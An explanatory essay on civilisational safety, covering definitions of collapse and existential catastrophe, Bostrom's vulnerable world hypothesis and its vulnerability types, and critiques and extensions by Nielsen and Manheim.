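# Civilisational safety: what it means for a society to be safe from misuse of powerful technology

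## What it means for a civilisation to be safe

A society has civilisational safety if, over a long period, it is unlikely to be devastated, to be captured by a few people, or to drift away from values its members would endorse. The term has no standard definition, and writers who use it, or a related term such as "existential security", disagree about which of these disasters it covers. Most of them came to the subject because of particular inventions. Nuclear weapons gave a handful of governments the means to ruin civilisation. Engineered pathogens might one day give the same means to a laboratory, or to one person in it, and some writers fear that artificial intelligence will let somebody seize a society, or remake its opinions, without killing anyone. A society that intends to keep such technologies needs some idea of what it would mean to live with them safely.

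Scholars of international relations had the same difficulty earlier with the word "security". Baldwin (1997), in *The concept of security*, complained that governments had suspended civil liberties and made war in the name of security, while the people who studied it made little effort to define it. The political scientist Arnold Wolfers had described security as the absence of threats to acquired values. Baldwin changed this to "a low probability of damage to acquired values", partly because a building code makes people more secure against earthquakes without making earthquakes less likely. On Baldwin's account, anyone who uses the word must say whose security is at issue and which of their values. Anyone comparing policies must also say how much security, against which threats, by what means, at what cost and over what period.

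For a whole civilisation, there is less doubt about whose security is at issue, so most of the disagreement is about what the society is protecting, from what, and for how long. People who don't state these can argue even when they agree on all the facts. For example, one person may call a city safe because burglary is rare there, while her neighbour, thinking of the sea level in 2100, calls it unsafe.

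Safety in this sense comes in degrees. Nobody can have absolute security, and a government that insisted on it would never know when to stop spending. Not everyone has accepted this. Baldwin quotes an American general, Jacob Devers, who held that a half-secure nation is not secure at all. Being safe is also different from feeling safe. Welch, in *The Meaning of ‘Security’*, gives the example of the *Titanic*, where most passengers were convinced that the ship could not sink. He defines security as an objective condition of relative safety from harm, and deliberately leaves open which things are worth securing.

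### Collapse, devastation and existential catastrophe

Collapse is the mildest outcome that a definition of safety might rule out. Researchers have often defined it as a loss of social complexity, in which hierarchies flatten or a central government breaks up. Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024), in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse*, disagree with this definition because an empire that splits into several working states has lost complexity, but its former subjects may be better off. They instead define collapse as a reduction in a society's collective material and organisational capacity that causes a hard-to-reverse loss of basic functioning. A society that has collapsed in this sense can no longer meet its people's essential needs, such as food, housing and physical security.

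In *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo define collapse as a society's failure to meet the basic needs of the majority, and apply this definition to the classic Maya. Both sides in the long dispute over the Maya agree that the class of divine kings had dwindled by the end of the classic period, around 900 to 1000 CE. Under the new definition, whether Maya society collapsed depends on why the population fell. It collapsed if people died of hunger, disease and war, but adapted if they mostly moved away in search of something better. An earlier definition by Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, which Daily Nous quotes in *Philosophers Call for more Scientific Research on “Civilization Collapse”*, included the rule of law among the functions a society must maintain. A society with a well-fed people and a lawless ruler might therefore count as collapsed under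 the earlier definition but not the later one.

The next threshold, civilisational devastation, applies to the whole world. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), defines it as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With some eight billion people alive, 15 per cent is about 1.2 billion deaths. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued invention will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He set the threshold well short of extinction because he wants to know how bad the harm must be to justify such drastic remedies. He supposes that even someone who deeply distrusts government surveillance would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction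 of a whole region. This is a good reason for a threshold of roughly that height, though it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The worst outcome is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) uses much the same wording. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, shows why "extinction" alone is not an adequate definition. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the extinction has to be premature. It also would not be a catastrophe in itself if our descendants evolved into another species, or left the Earth and did well elsewhere. More important, some outcomes look about as bad as extinction even though people survive them. Greaves mentions a war or pandemic that leaves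 a small population at subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning, and an oppressive regime that uses technology to take permanent control of the world.

Greaves's remedy is to define an existential catastrophe as any event roughly as bad as premature extinction. If "bad" refers to how things actually turn out, people living just after a global takeover could not know whether it had been an existential catastrophe, since the dictatorship might prove short-lived. Greaves therefore also examines definitions based on the loss of *expected* value, which people can at least estimate at the time. What a writer means by "value" or "potential" can depend on an entire moral philosophy, and *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) objects that such definitions tie everyone's future to one group's ideals.

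These outcomes overlap and do not form a neat scale. World output could halve for eleven years while most people still had food and shelter, which would be devastation without collapse. The Pacific state of Tuvalu could lose its territory to the sea, and its people could become stateless refugees, without visibly changing the world totals.

### Being lucky and being safe

Bostrom knows of no civilisation that has destroyed itself with its own inventions, and he doesn't think good policy is the main reason: "We have just been lucky." His main example is the atomic bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. It turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. If a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough, Bostrom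 argues, no government could have kept the secret for long or removed the ingredients from circulation. Physics made the bomb hard to build, and no government had arranged that. Bostrom grants that treaties have helped since then, but they have been much easier to enforce because the material is scarce.

A lucky society and a safe one can have identical histories, but they differ in how likely disaster was. If the chance of a civilisation-ending disaster is *r* every year, the chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

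| Risk each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically nil |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An annual risk of 0.1 per cent is nearly negligible over one lifetime, but over a millennium it leaves a society with a 37 per cent chance of surviving. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of survival falls that low within a century. A century without disaster is weak evidence of which risk a society faces, because it is only about two and a half times as likely at an annual risk of 0.1 per cent as at 1 per cent.

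*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) states that if the annual risk of destruction is constant and above zero, the chance of surviving for ever is zero. Cutting that risk tenfold only lets a civilisation last ten times as long at the same odds. To have any chance of lasting indefinitely, a civilisation, like the data on a hard drive, must become safer as it ages. One way is to make many independent copies, as living things do. A civilisation that has no copy of itself must get steadily better at foreseeing what could destroy it.

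The risk also has to fall fast enough that its total over all future time is finite. The chance of survival is then *e* raised to minus that total (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024, *Existential Risk and Growth*). If the risk starts at 1 per cent a century and drops by a tenth each century, the total is 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 0.1, and the chance of surviving every future century is about 90 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord uses these numbers in *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted in *What is existential security* (Aird, 2020). If the risk instead stays at 1 per cent a century, humanity has about a hundred more centuries on average. Even a risk that keeps falling may not fall fast enough. If it is 1 per cent in the first year, half of that in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, it shrinks towards zero, but its sum grows without limit and disaster is certain eventually.

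It may come very late, however. On that last schedule a society would still have about an 87 per cent chance of lasting a million years, which is a reason not to take "for ever" too literally. Aird makes a similar point about constant risks, noting that one chance in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1 per cent over a trillion years. In practice, if today's annual risk is anywhere near the upper rows of the table, it has to fall a long way and stay low. Natural causes are not the main worry. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that puts the risk of extinction from them below one in 870,000 a year, which is at most about 0.1 per cent over a thousand years.

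Freezing its technology would not by itself make a society safe. In the simplest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk depends on technology alone, so the society would keep whatever risk its current technology carries, and the total risk over time would keep growing. A real society might still reduce that risk by improving its institutions.

### Misuse, accident and ordinary choices

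A billion deaths can come about in different ways, and a society may be well protected against one but vulnerable to another. Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology by an individual, group, company or state to cause serious harm. Very few people share the motives of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that sought nuclear and biological weapons, but ordinary motives can also lead to misuse. A government that launches a nuclear first strike because it believes its rival is about to do the same may be acting from fear.

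Powerful technology can also do harm that nobody intended. In 1954 American scientists tested a new bomb, Castle Bravo, which they expected to yield 6 megatons and at most 8. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in it would add to the explosion. Before the first atomic test, in 1945, their predecessors had calculated whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and had rightly concluded that it would not. Bostrom thinks it fortunate that the mistake was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the earlier one.

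Harm can also build up from many ordinary choices. Each driver adds very little to global warming, and none intends to cause it. Bostrom imagines a world whose climate is so much more sensitive than ours that the same traffic and power stations would heat it by 15 or 20 degrees, and the police could not prevent this by arresting any one person.

These categories overlap. Suppose the Manhattan Project scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and had gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have intended it, but "accident" seems too kind a word. Bostrom groups this case with the nuclear first strike, because in both a rival's presence makes the dangerous act look prudent. The classification matters mostly for choosing a remedy, since police may stop a poisoner but can't prevent a scientific mistake about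 lithium.

### Three imagined societies

Imagine three societies, each of which has just passed a century without a disaster of any kind.

In the first civilisation, a simple recipe would let anyone destroy a city with household materials, but nobody has found it. The universities are open, the police are few, and the citizens argue about taxes, unaware that they are in danger.

In the second, everybody knows the recipe. Sensors follow each person through the day, and guards arrive within minutes if someone picks up the three objects it calls for. Bostrom thinks that a world of easy mass destruction would need something like this, and he describes a cruder form, with paid informants, police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. No city has burned, but nobody has a private life, and the people who run the system could use it for any other purpose they liked.

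In the third, nobody wants to burn a city. The government learned how to change what people believe and want in ways that bypass their judgement, and it used the method to make them content. Violence has disappeared. When asked whether they are happy with the way they live, citizens sincerely say yes.

None of these societies has crossed Bostrom's line. If safety is a matter of risk over time, the first looks the least safe, because a student could stumble on a dangerous idea, and every new laboratory makes that likely to happen sooner. The second instead depends on its guards staying both competent and decent for as long as the recipe exists. The third is harder to judge. Its people no longer threaten one another, but whoever can persuade a population to be content can persuade it of other things, and it is not clear who would notice a danger that the government preferred to ignore.

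Whether a society counts as safe also depends on what is considered worth protecting. If that includes freedom, the second society fails, although its defenders can reply that dead people have no freedom either. The third would puzzle even people who agree that a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe, because its citizens live well as far as they can tell, while most people in Greaves's example of such a regime live badly. Someone who thinks that only felt happiness counts may find nothing to regret. Someone who thinks that people's values are their own only if they can reject them will say that this society was lost before anyone was harmed. Its citizens cannot settle the question by voting, because the government would already have determined how they voted.

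## Safety as surviving dangerous inventions

In the first of these societies, a simple recipe for destroying a city exists and nobody has found it yet. Bostrom thinks our civilisation may be in the same position. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are inventions that do good, and grey ones do moderate harm or a mixture of good and harm. A black ball is a technology that, "invariably or by default", destroys the civilisation that invents it. Over the past ten thousand years people have drawn many balls, mostly white, and the world's population has grown about a thousandfold. Humanity as a whole has never drawn a black ball, although European ships and weapons had a similar effect on the peoples of the Americas and Australia. Balls can't be put back, because people can't un-invent a technology. If the urn holds a black ball, a society that keeps drawing will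 eventually reach it.

On this view a civilisation is safe only if it could survive the inventions it has yet to make. This standard is demanding, particularly because Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people, as well as machines, as technologies.

### Easy nukes

Bostrom works through what Szilard and his government could have done if Szilard had discovered in 1933 that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

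Szilard would first try to keep the discovery secret by persuading other physicists not to publish anything that might lead to it. Few would listen if he gave no reason, but explaining would reveal the secret to the people best able to use it. The real Szilard faced a milder form of this dilemma when he asked colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission. He had some success, but some scientists objected because they wanted their work in print or held openness sacred. In the imagined case, partial success would not be enough, because physics would keep advancing and an inventive student could soon work out the recipe unaided.

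Szilard then confides in Einstein, and the two write to President Roosevelt, as they did in fact. The real American government responded by building the bomb as fast as it could, but in this scenario the government tries to ban nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories. It has to defend the ban in Congress and the courts without revealing the reason for it. Universities close their physics departments. The dismissed physicists have time to wonder what the government is hiding, and some of them work it out and tell their friends to show that they know. Someone who opposes the ban may publish the secret on principle. The American magazine *The Progressive* did something similar in the late 1970s, when it printed hydrogen bomb secrets despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.

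Even very discreet people can't keep such a secret if there are enough of them. Suppose 1,000 people know it and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that all of them stay quiet for the year is 0.995 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.7 per cent. Even if they all did, scientists in other countries would make the discovery themselves.

The remaining option is to remove the ingredients. The public would probably support the attempt after a few cities had been destroyed, but no civilisation can do without metal. A government could ban glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but broken glass would remain scattered across the landscape for years. It could also seize batteries and magnets, though some people would have hidden theirs. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and the curious would continue to destroy cities.

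In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people live without electricity or glass and have abandoned the cities, and the police may execute anyone they find with forbidden materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who could assemble another bomb. Even then the danger could return, because the survivors would remember how to build the bomb, and their descendants could do so as soon as they relearned how to make glass and electricity.

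None of this could happen with real nuclear weapons, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1933. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) estimates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity. Bombs are expensive because that energy is hard to release, and nobody could have known how hard before nuclear fission had been studied.

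### The hypothesis and the world it describes

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has by then moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

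Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition. Two of its three features are a limited capacity for preventive policing and limited global governance. States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an act virtually impossible, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Even well-run states, for example, fail to prevent all murders. The world also has no dependable way to make states cooperate, above all where they believe their vital security is at stake.

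The third feature is the variety of human motives. Many people and governments act largely for money, power, status or comfort. A very few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if doing so severely harmed them.

The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that civilisation is doomed. The world could change one or more of these features in time, which Bostrom calls stabilisation. A vulnerability can also close without this, if somebody invents an affordable defence or if people lose the ability to make the dangerous thing. Where neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently, as he thinks may be the case with nuclear explosions.

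Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but claims that, on the available evidence, it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter version for general readers by Bostrom and van der Merwe, takes the same position. The claim is modest, but it gives some reason not to assume without argument that the world will be able to manage whatever it invents.

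The hypothesis is hard to settle because it concerns all the technologies that people might ever develop, and nobody can try them all. Nielsen notes that somebody could refute the optimists by inventing a cheap device that killed everyone, but even this would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why. In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. This assumes the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. His example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which individuals could make nuclear weapons from common materials.

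A more destructive technology can make the world vulnerable even if it is harder to use. Bostrom imagines a team of five semi-skilled people who need a whole year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably escape, so the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same team could instead spend the year making a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, the world would be vulnerable, because only one team anywhere would have to succeed. Someone who could make a hydrogen bomb at a kitchen sink would still struggle to destroy civilisation alone, since he would have to carry bombs to hundreds of cities without the police catching him. But if anyone could make such a bomb, hundreds of people might each destroy one city without coordinating.

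In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is a variation on the Cold War. By the mid-1960s each superpower could expect enough of its weapons to survive a surprise attack that it could destroy the attacker in return. Missile submarines were especially useful because an enemy was unlikely to find them all. Keeping bombers permanently in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely, and a very large force of missiles in hardened silos would itself have threatened the other side with a disarming attack. Bostrom imagines that submarines had been easy to track, that one explosion could disable other warheads over a much wider area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time. Whichever side struck first would then have survived more or less intact and destroyed the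 other.

This is dangerous because even a small suspicion of attack can give a country reason to strike first. Suppose that a country loses *L* if its rival strikes it and *c* if it strikes first, where *c* covers things like fallout and a worldwide depression. If it thinks that the rival will strike with probability *q*, it loses *qL* on average by waiting, so it loses less by striking first whenever *q* is greater than *c*/*L*. If *c* is a tenth of *L*, a suspicion of just over 10 per cent is enough. When the victim can retaliate, *c* is nearly as large as *L*, and a government would have to be almost certain of an attack before it gained anything by striking first. Each government also becomes more suspicious because it knows that the other is making the same calculation, so a war can start even if neither wants one.

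The real Cold War may have come closer to this than strategists believed at the time. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled that the Americans could once identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastating. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", an imaginary world with a much more sensitive climate. To make it a real threat to civilisation, he also supposes that fossil fuels are more plentiful, clean energy is more expensive and geoengineering doesn't work. He concedes that such a planet would probably never have produced a civilisation, because carbon dioxide stood at some 4,000 parts per million in the Cambrian period, against about 410 when he was writing, and the resulting heat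 would have disrupted the evolution of complex life. A more plausible example would be an industrial gas that barely occurs in nature. Chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases, and industry might have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed their effect on the climate.

In both Type-2a and Type-2b, ordinary motives are enough to cause disaster. Car exhaust would not matter if only a small fraction of the people who could drive did so, whereas easy nukes would be disastrous even if only a small fraction of humanity used them.

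In the last category, Type-0, a technology carries a hidden risk, and the default result of discovering the technology is that people devastate civilisation by accident. Bostrom's example is "surprising strangelets", in which a physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into strange matter and destroys the Earth. Physicists have analysed this possibility and found its probability negligible. Bostrom accepts the result, but thinks such an analysis is far more likely to contain a mistake than to be sound and still be followed by the disaster.

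The Castle Bravo test is an example of such a mistake. The scientists had given their forecast a margin of error, but the margin was too small because it rested on the same false assumption about lithium as the forecast. Lithium-7, the isotope they had discounted, contributed more energy than lithium-6. The explosion was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It destroyed much of the equipment the scientists had set up to measure it, and its fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

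A very small risk estimate can be far too low if the analysis behind it might be wrong. Suppose that physicists put the risk of an experiment at one in a billion, but that one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious error. If the experiment has even a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster when the analysis is wrong, the overall risk is about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate.

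Bostrom finds it ambiguous whether igniting the atmosphere would count as a Type-0 disaster. He imagines a history, "Castle Bravissimo", in which a nuclear explosion could set fire to the air, the Manhattan Project scientists overlooked this as easily as their successors overlooked the lithium-7, and life on Earth ended in 1945. The ambiguity comes from his definition of "inadvertent". A Type-0 disaster has to result from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate, so the people in charge would have gone ahead even if they and their rivals had been able to agree on what to do.

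The earlier case of a known 1 per cent risk fails this test. If ten more years of study would have settled the question, the Americans and the Germans would presumably both have been better off waiting, so the race was to blame and the case is Type-2a. In Castle Bravissimo nobody knows of the risk, and it is unclear how much the miscalculation is to blame and how much the race is. Bostrom sees a present-day version in the race to build superintelligent machines, where a leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody more reckless.

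### Giving up technology and changing people

Bostrom concludes that only much stronger preventive policing and global governance would give general protection. To reach that conclusion, he has to show that two other remedies, giving up technology and changing what people want, would not be enough.

The surest way to avoid inventing a technology that destroys civilisation is to stop developing new technology. Bostrom uses the word "technology" so broadly that this would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. He thinks that unrealistic, and adds that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does favour giving up particular lines of research. Using lasers to enrich uranium, for instance, might make nuclear power slightly cheaper, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a bomb. Scientists often reply that if they don't develop something,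 somebody else will. Bostrom answers that a scientist whose work didn't affect the date of a discovery would be wasting his time anyway, and that even a month's delay can matter if the world is in danger every month until a defence arrives. Slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones can therefore give society more time to develop defences, but it can't solve the problem if the defence is far harder to develop than the weapon, or if no defence is possible.

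The benefit of changing people's motives depends on the type of vulnerability. For Type-1, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The reduction is small because so little is known about the next black ball. A technology that lets an average person kill a million people might about as easily let him kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of willing destroyers needed to devastate civilisation could therefore lie anywhere across several powers of ten, with each power of ten about equally likely. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed falls between the residual's old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a power of ten, so over a range of four powers of ten, halving matters in 0.3 ÷ 4, or 7.5 per cent, of cases. This calculation assumes that the present residual is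 large enough to devastate civilisation in every case. Reducing the residual would help more if it were already close to zero.

Screening can help for a while if a dangerous technique at first requires specialised equipment. For a few years, only the staff of certain laboratories might be able to misuse it, and their employers could check them more carefully.

There is more hope for Type-2a, because only a handful of governments may matter. Bostrom remarks that the possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming between two countries as friendly as Finland and Sweden. Making rivals friendly is hard, but easier than reforming every would-be mass murderer in the world.

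Bostrom illustrates Type-2b with an action that is open to almost everyone and saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of a year's income. If half the world's population takes it, civilisation is devastated. Judging by how little most people give to global charity, he guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. Even if the threshold were a full 1 per cent, and a great moral improvement doubled it to 2 per cent, someone who earns $40,000 and would once have given in for $400 would hold out only until the saving reached $800. The improvement would protect the world only from technologies whose private benefit lies between 1 and 2 per cent of income, because too few people would have acted for less, and enough would still act for more. For comparison, a car is worth far more than 2 per cent of income to most people who drive to work.

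Bostrom mentions two reasons why this may be too pessimistic. People might sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than they do to help strangers, in which case their charitable giving is a poor guide to what they would give up. Slightly kinder people might also vote for stronger institutions, which could then stop the harmful action however much individuals gain from it. The second possibility seems more important, since societies have seldom relied on conscience alone to deal with pollution. But it works through governance, so it is hardly an alternative to Bostrom's remedy.

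### How likely is "extremely likely"?

The vulnerable world hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, which excludes some very dangerous worlds. President Kennedy believed that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Others, including the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, have held that the probability of nuclear war was always very low. Even if Kennedy was right, nuclear war was not "extremely likely". One could therefore consistently reject the hypothesis and still believe that technology has a 30 per cent chance of ruining the world.

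In another way the threshold is too easy to meet, because Bostrom sets no time limit. Given long enough, even a small constant risk makes devastation extremely likely. His examples suggest that he means something much faster. He thinks that if one moderately skilled team could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years. The hypothesis is more useful if read as a claim about years or decades, though he doesn't say so.

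He has a reason for setting the bar high, since a small or remote risk would not justify such drastic remedies. He also writes that the strength of the case for them is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That seems to overlook worlds with a lower risk, such as a 30 per cent chance of devastation, where people would also have some reason to accept more policing.

Nielsen deals with the middle ground better. He contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. He treats the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a continuum, and deliberately avoids making one the strict negation of the other. Someone who places our world between them still has to work out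 how large the risk is and how serious the drawbacks of each remedy would be, since neither hypothesis specifies these.

### Is invention like drawing from an urn?

If nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, nobody can choose to invent the safe things first. Bostrom therefore amends the metaphor. The balls could have different textures, with some correlation between texture and colour, so that people get a clue before they draw. Elastic bands could join some of the balls, so that drawing one pulls out others. The urn must also be long and narrow, since some inventions have to come before others, and many competing people are reaching into it at once.

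Even after these amendments, each ball's colour is still fixed from the start. Nielsen once thought, similarly, that the laws of physics and a civilisation's level of technology determined whether there were "recipes for ruin", his term for simple instructions for causing a catastrophe cheaply. He now thinks this too simple. Whether a new molecule can start a pandemic depends partly on which antibodies people's immune systems can already make. Fire is less dangerous in a town with fire engines, fire-resistant materials and building laws. The danger depends on the whole collection of technologies and institutions, so one invention can make others safer or more dangerous.

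This weakens the argument that a society which keeps inventing must eventually be destroyed, because that argument assumes each invention is about as dangerous as the last. If good inventions keep lowering the danger fast enough, a society could go on inventing for ever with a decent chance of survival. This objection does not apply to the exact hypothesis, which concerns sets of capabilities rather than single inventions. But the hypothesis then requires a terrible invention that can also defeat every defence available at the time.

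The original urn is more realistic than it looks about whether people can foresee the danger. Admiral William Leahy, the American chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. He was an expert, and had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy, but he lacked knowledge of nuclear physics that was only a few decades old.

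Nielsen invents a planet to show how complete such ignorance could be. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary flames, and its deserts are magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and would think the idea absurd. One day a chemist makes a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium ignites and burns so hot that it breaks down the carbon dioxide, which releases more oxygen, and the fire spreads across the deserts. Nielsen has only roughly checked the chemistry, so the planet is just an illustration.

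An easy catastrophe could be possible even if nature has never stumbled on one, contrary to a common reassurance. Natural processes combine matter at random, and there are so many possible arrangements that even billions of years cover only a minute fraction. A chemist who understands what she is looking for can go straight to the dangerous ones. Texture, in Bostrom's sense, may help biologists recognise a dangerous line of research by its resemblance to earlier dangerous work, but it would not have helped the first chemist on the magnesium planet, who had no such work to compare hers with.

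### Collapse without a black ball

The disasters discussed so far each come from a particular capability. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim argues that white and grey balls could be enough to cause disaster. As technologies accumulate, they come to depend on one another, and the failure of one can bring down the rest. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, this fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

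He begins with a simple model of a system that needs all of its *N* parts. If part *i* fails with probability *F*ᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ). If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, a system with ten parts has nearly a 10 per cent chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has a 63 per cent chance. If each of the hundred parts had an independent backup, the chance would drop to about 1 per cent. But many modern backups are not independent, because a second copy of a program usually has the same bug as the first.

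Farming is Manheim's main example. The old farm depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and if a horse died the farmer could often borrow one from a neighbour. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised chips and a remote server that sets how much water the corn gets. If the server fails, many farms lose it at once, and the farmers may no longer have the equipment or the older workers they would need to go back to the previous method.

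Such dependence can be hard to see. Car makers had been trying to reduce the risks in their supply chains before the Japanese tsunami of 2011, but they discovered only afterwards that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which the disaster had shut.

Manheim doesn't think companies will solve the problem by themselves. A firm can at worst go out of business, so it has no commercial reason to insure against the wider damage its failure might do. Moderate care may even make things worse, because when breakdowns are rarer, people keep adding to a system for longer before they learn it is fragile, and more depends on it when it fails.

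This would end in collapse only if people were also unable to return to simpler methods, and if failures were rare enough for complexity to grow far beyond what anyone could repair or replace. The failures would also have to spread from one system to another or have a common cause. Manheim says his argument would be refuted if new technologies favoured robustness in every critical area, if society became rich enough to afford plenty of spares, or if engineers became good at finding weak points in advance. He admits that the internet is already a partial counterexample, because its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail.

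The argument is plausible as an account of why large systems break down in surprising ways, but much weaker as a prediction of near-certain collapse. A shortage of metallic paint is far less serious than the end of agriculture, and the examples don't show that complexity grows faster than people's ability to repair things. Manheim himself thinks the risk on farms is probably not yet critical.

Manheim presents fragility as a fifth kind of vulnerable world, not as a refutation of Bostrom. Much of it would fit into Type-2b, since many firms each save a little money by making the whole economy slightly less robust. The rest resembles Type-0, because nobody knows about the weak point until it fails. The difference matters more for remedies. Manheim agrees with Bostrom that effective global governance and limits on technology could help. But police who could stop every would-be mass murderer would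 not reduce this risk at all, and neither would making people's motives more alike. He wants researchers and their funders to look for hidden dependencies and to put more money into technologies that make other systems resilient.

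## Safety as protection a society keeps producing

Manheim's remedies cost money, and somebody has to maintain them for as long as the systems last. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), Nielsen thinks of safety in general this way, and calls the protective ideas, technologies and institutions that a society produces its "supply of safety". He admits that it is strange to treat safety as a quantity. The phrase is still useful for asking which kinds of safety a society produces too little of, and why.

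Over four centuries, technology has greatly increased the harm that one person can do, yet violence between people has declined. A common explanation, which Nielsen takes seriously, is that norms, cooperation and institutions improved faster than weapons did. He doubts this will continue by itself if artificial superintelligence (a system far better than an intelligent person at nearly all intellectual work) speeds up science. Institutions change slowly, so people could learn to make new weapons long before they organise a defence.

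### How vulnerable is the world, and what changes that?

In *Which Future?* (2026), Nielsen argues that the world's place on the continuum between friendly and vulnerable changes over time, so "is the world vulnerable?" is not the best question. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction, but they could not have wiped out humanity. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He believes bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller groups, at much lower cost. This last claim is the most disputable, because it depends on how capable such groups are.

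Nielsen therefore asks how vulnerable the world is and what would make it less so. The answer depends partly on the order in which people invent things. An effective missile shield, for example, would have very different effects if someone built it before several countries had long-range missiles rather than after. Nielsen also thinks people have more choice over what they invent than Bostrom's urn suggests, because the number of possible technologies grows so fast with their complexity that people will never invent most of them.

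He concedes that simple inventions may be close to inevitable, and the inventions he fears most, "recipes for ruin", are simple by definition. But a recipe that is simple to follow can be very hard to discover, as the atomic bomb was, and a society may have some control over whether anyone does the difficult science that leads to it.

Nielsen asks how a civilisation can keep supplying enough safety to flourish and defend itself while preserving humane values. No society can solve this problem once and for all. He points out that even if machines wiped out humanity, they would then have to guard against more powerful machines.

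### Why safeguards on one system are not enough

Nielsen starts from the claim that any deep understanding of nature is dual-use, meaning people can use it for harm as well as good. His main example is the design of viruses. Doctors already use modified viruses to treat spinal muscular atrophy and melanoma. To design better ones, biologists have to learn to control how a virus evades the immune system, how fast it spreads and how often it has lethal side effects. Someone who knows how to make lethal side effects rarer can probably also make them more common.

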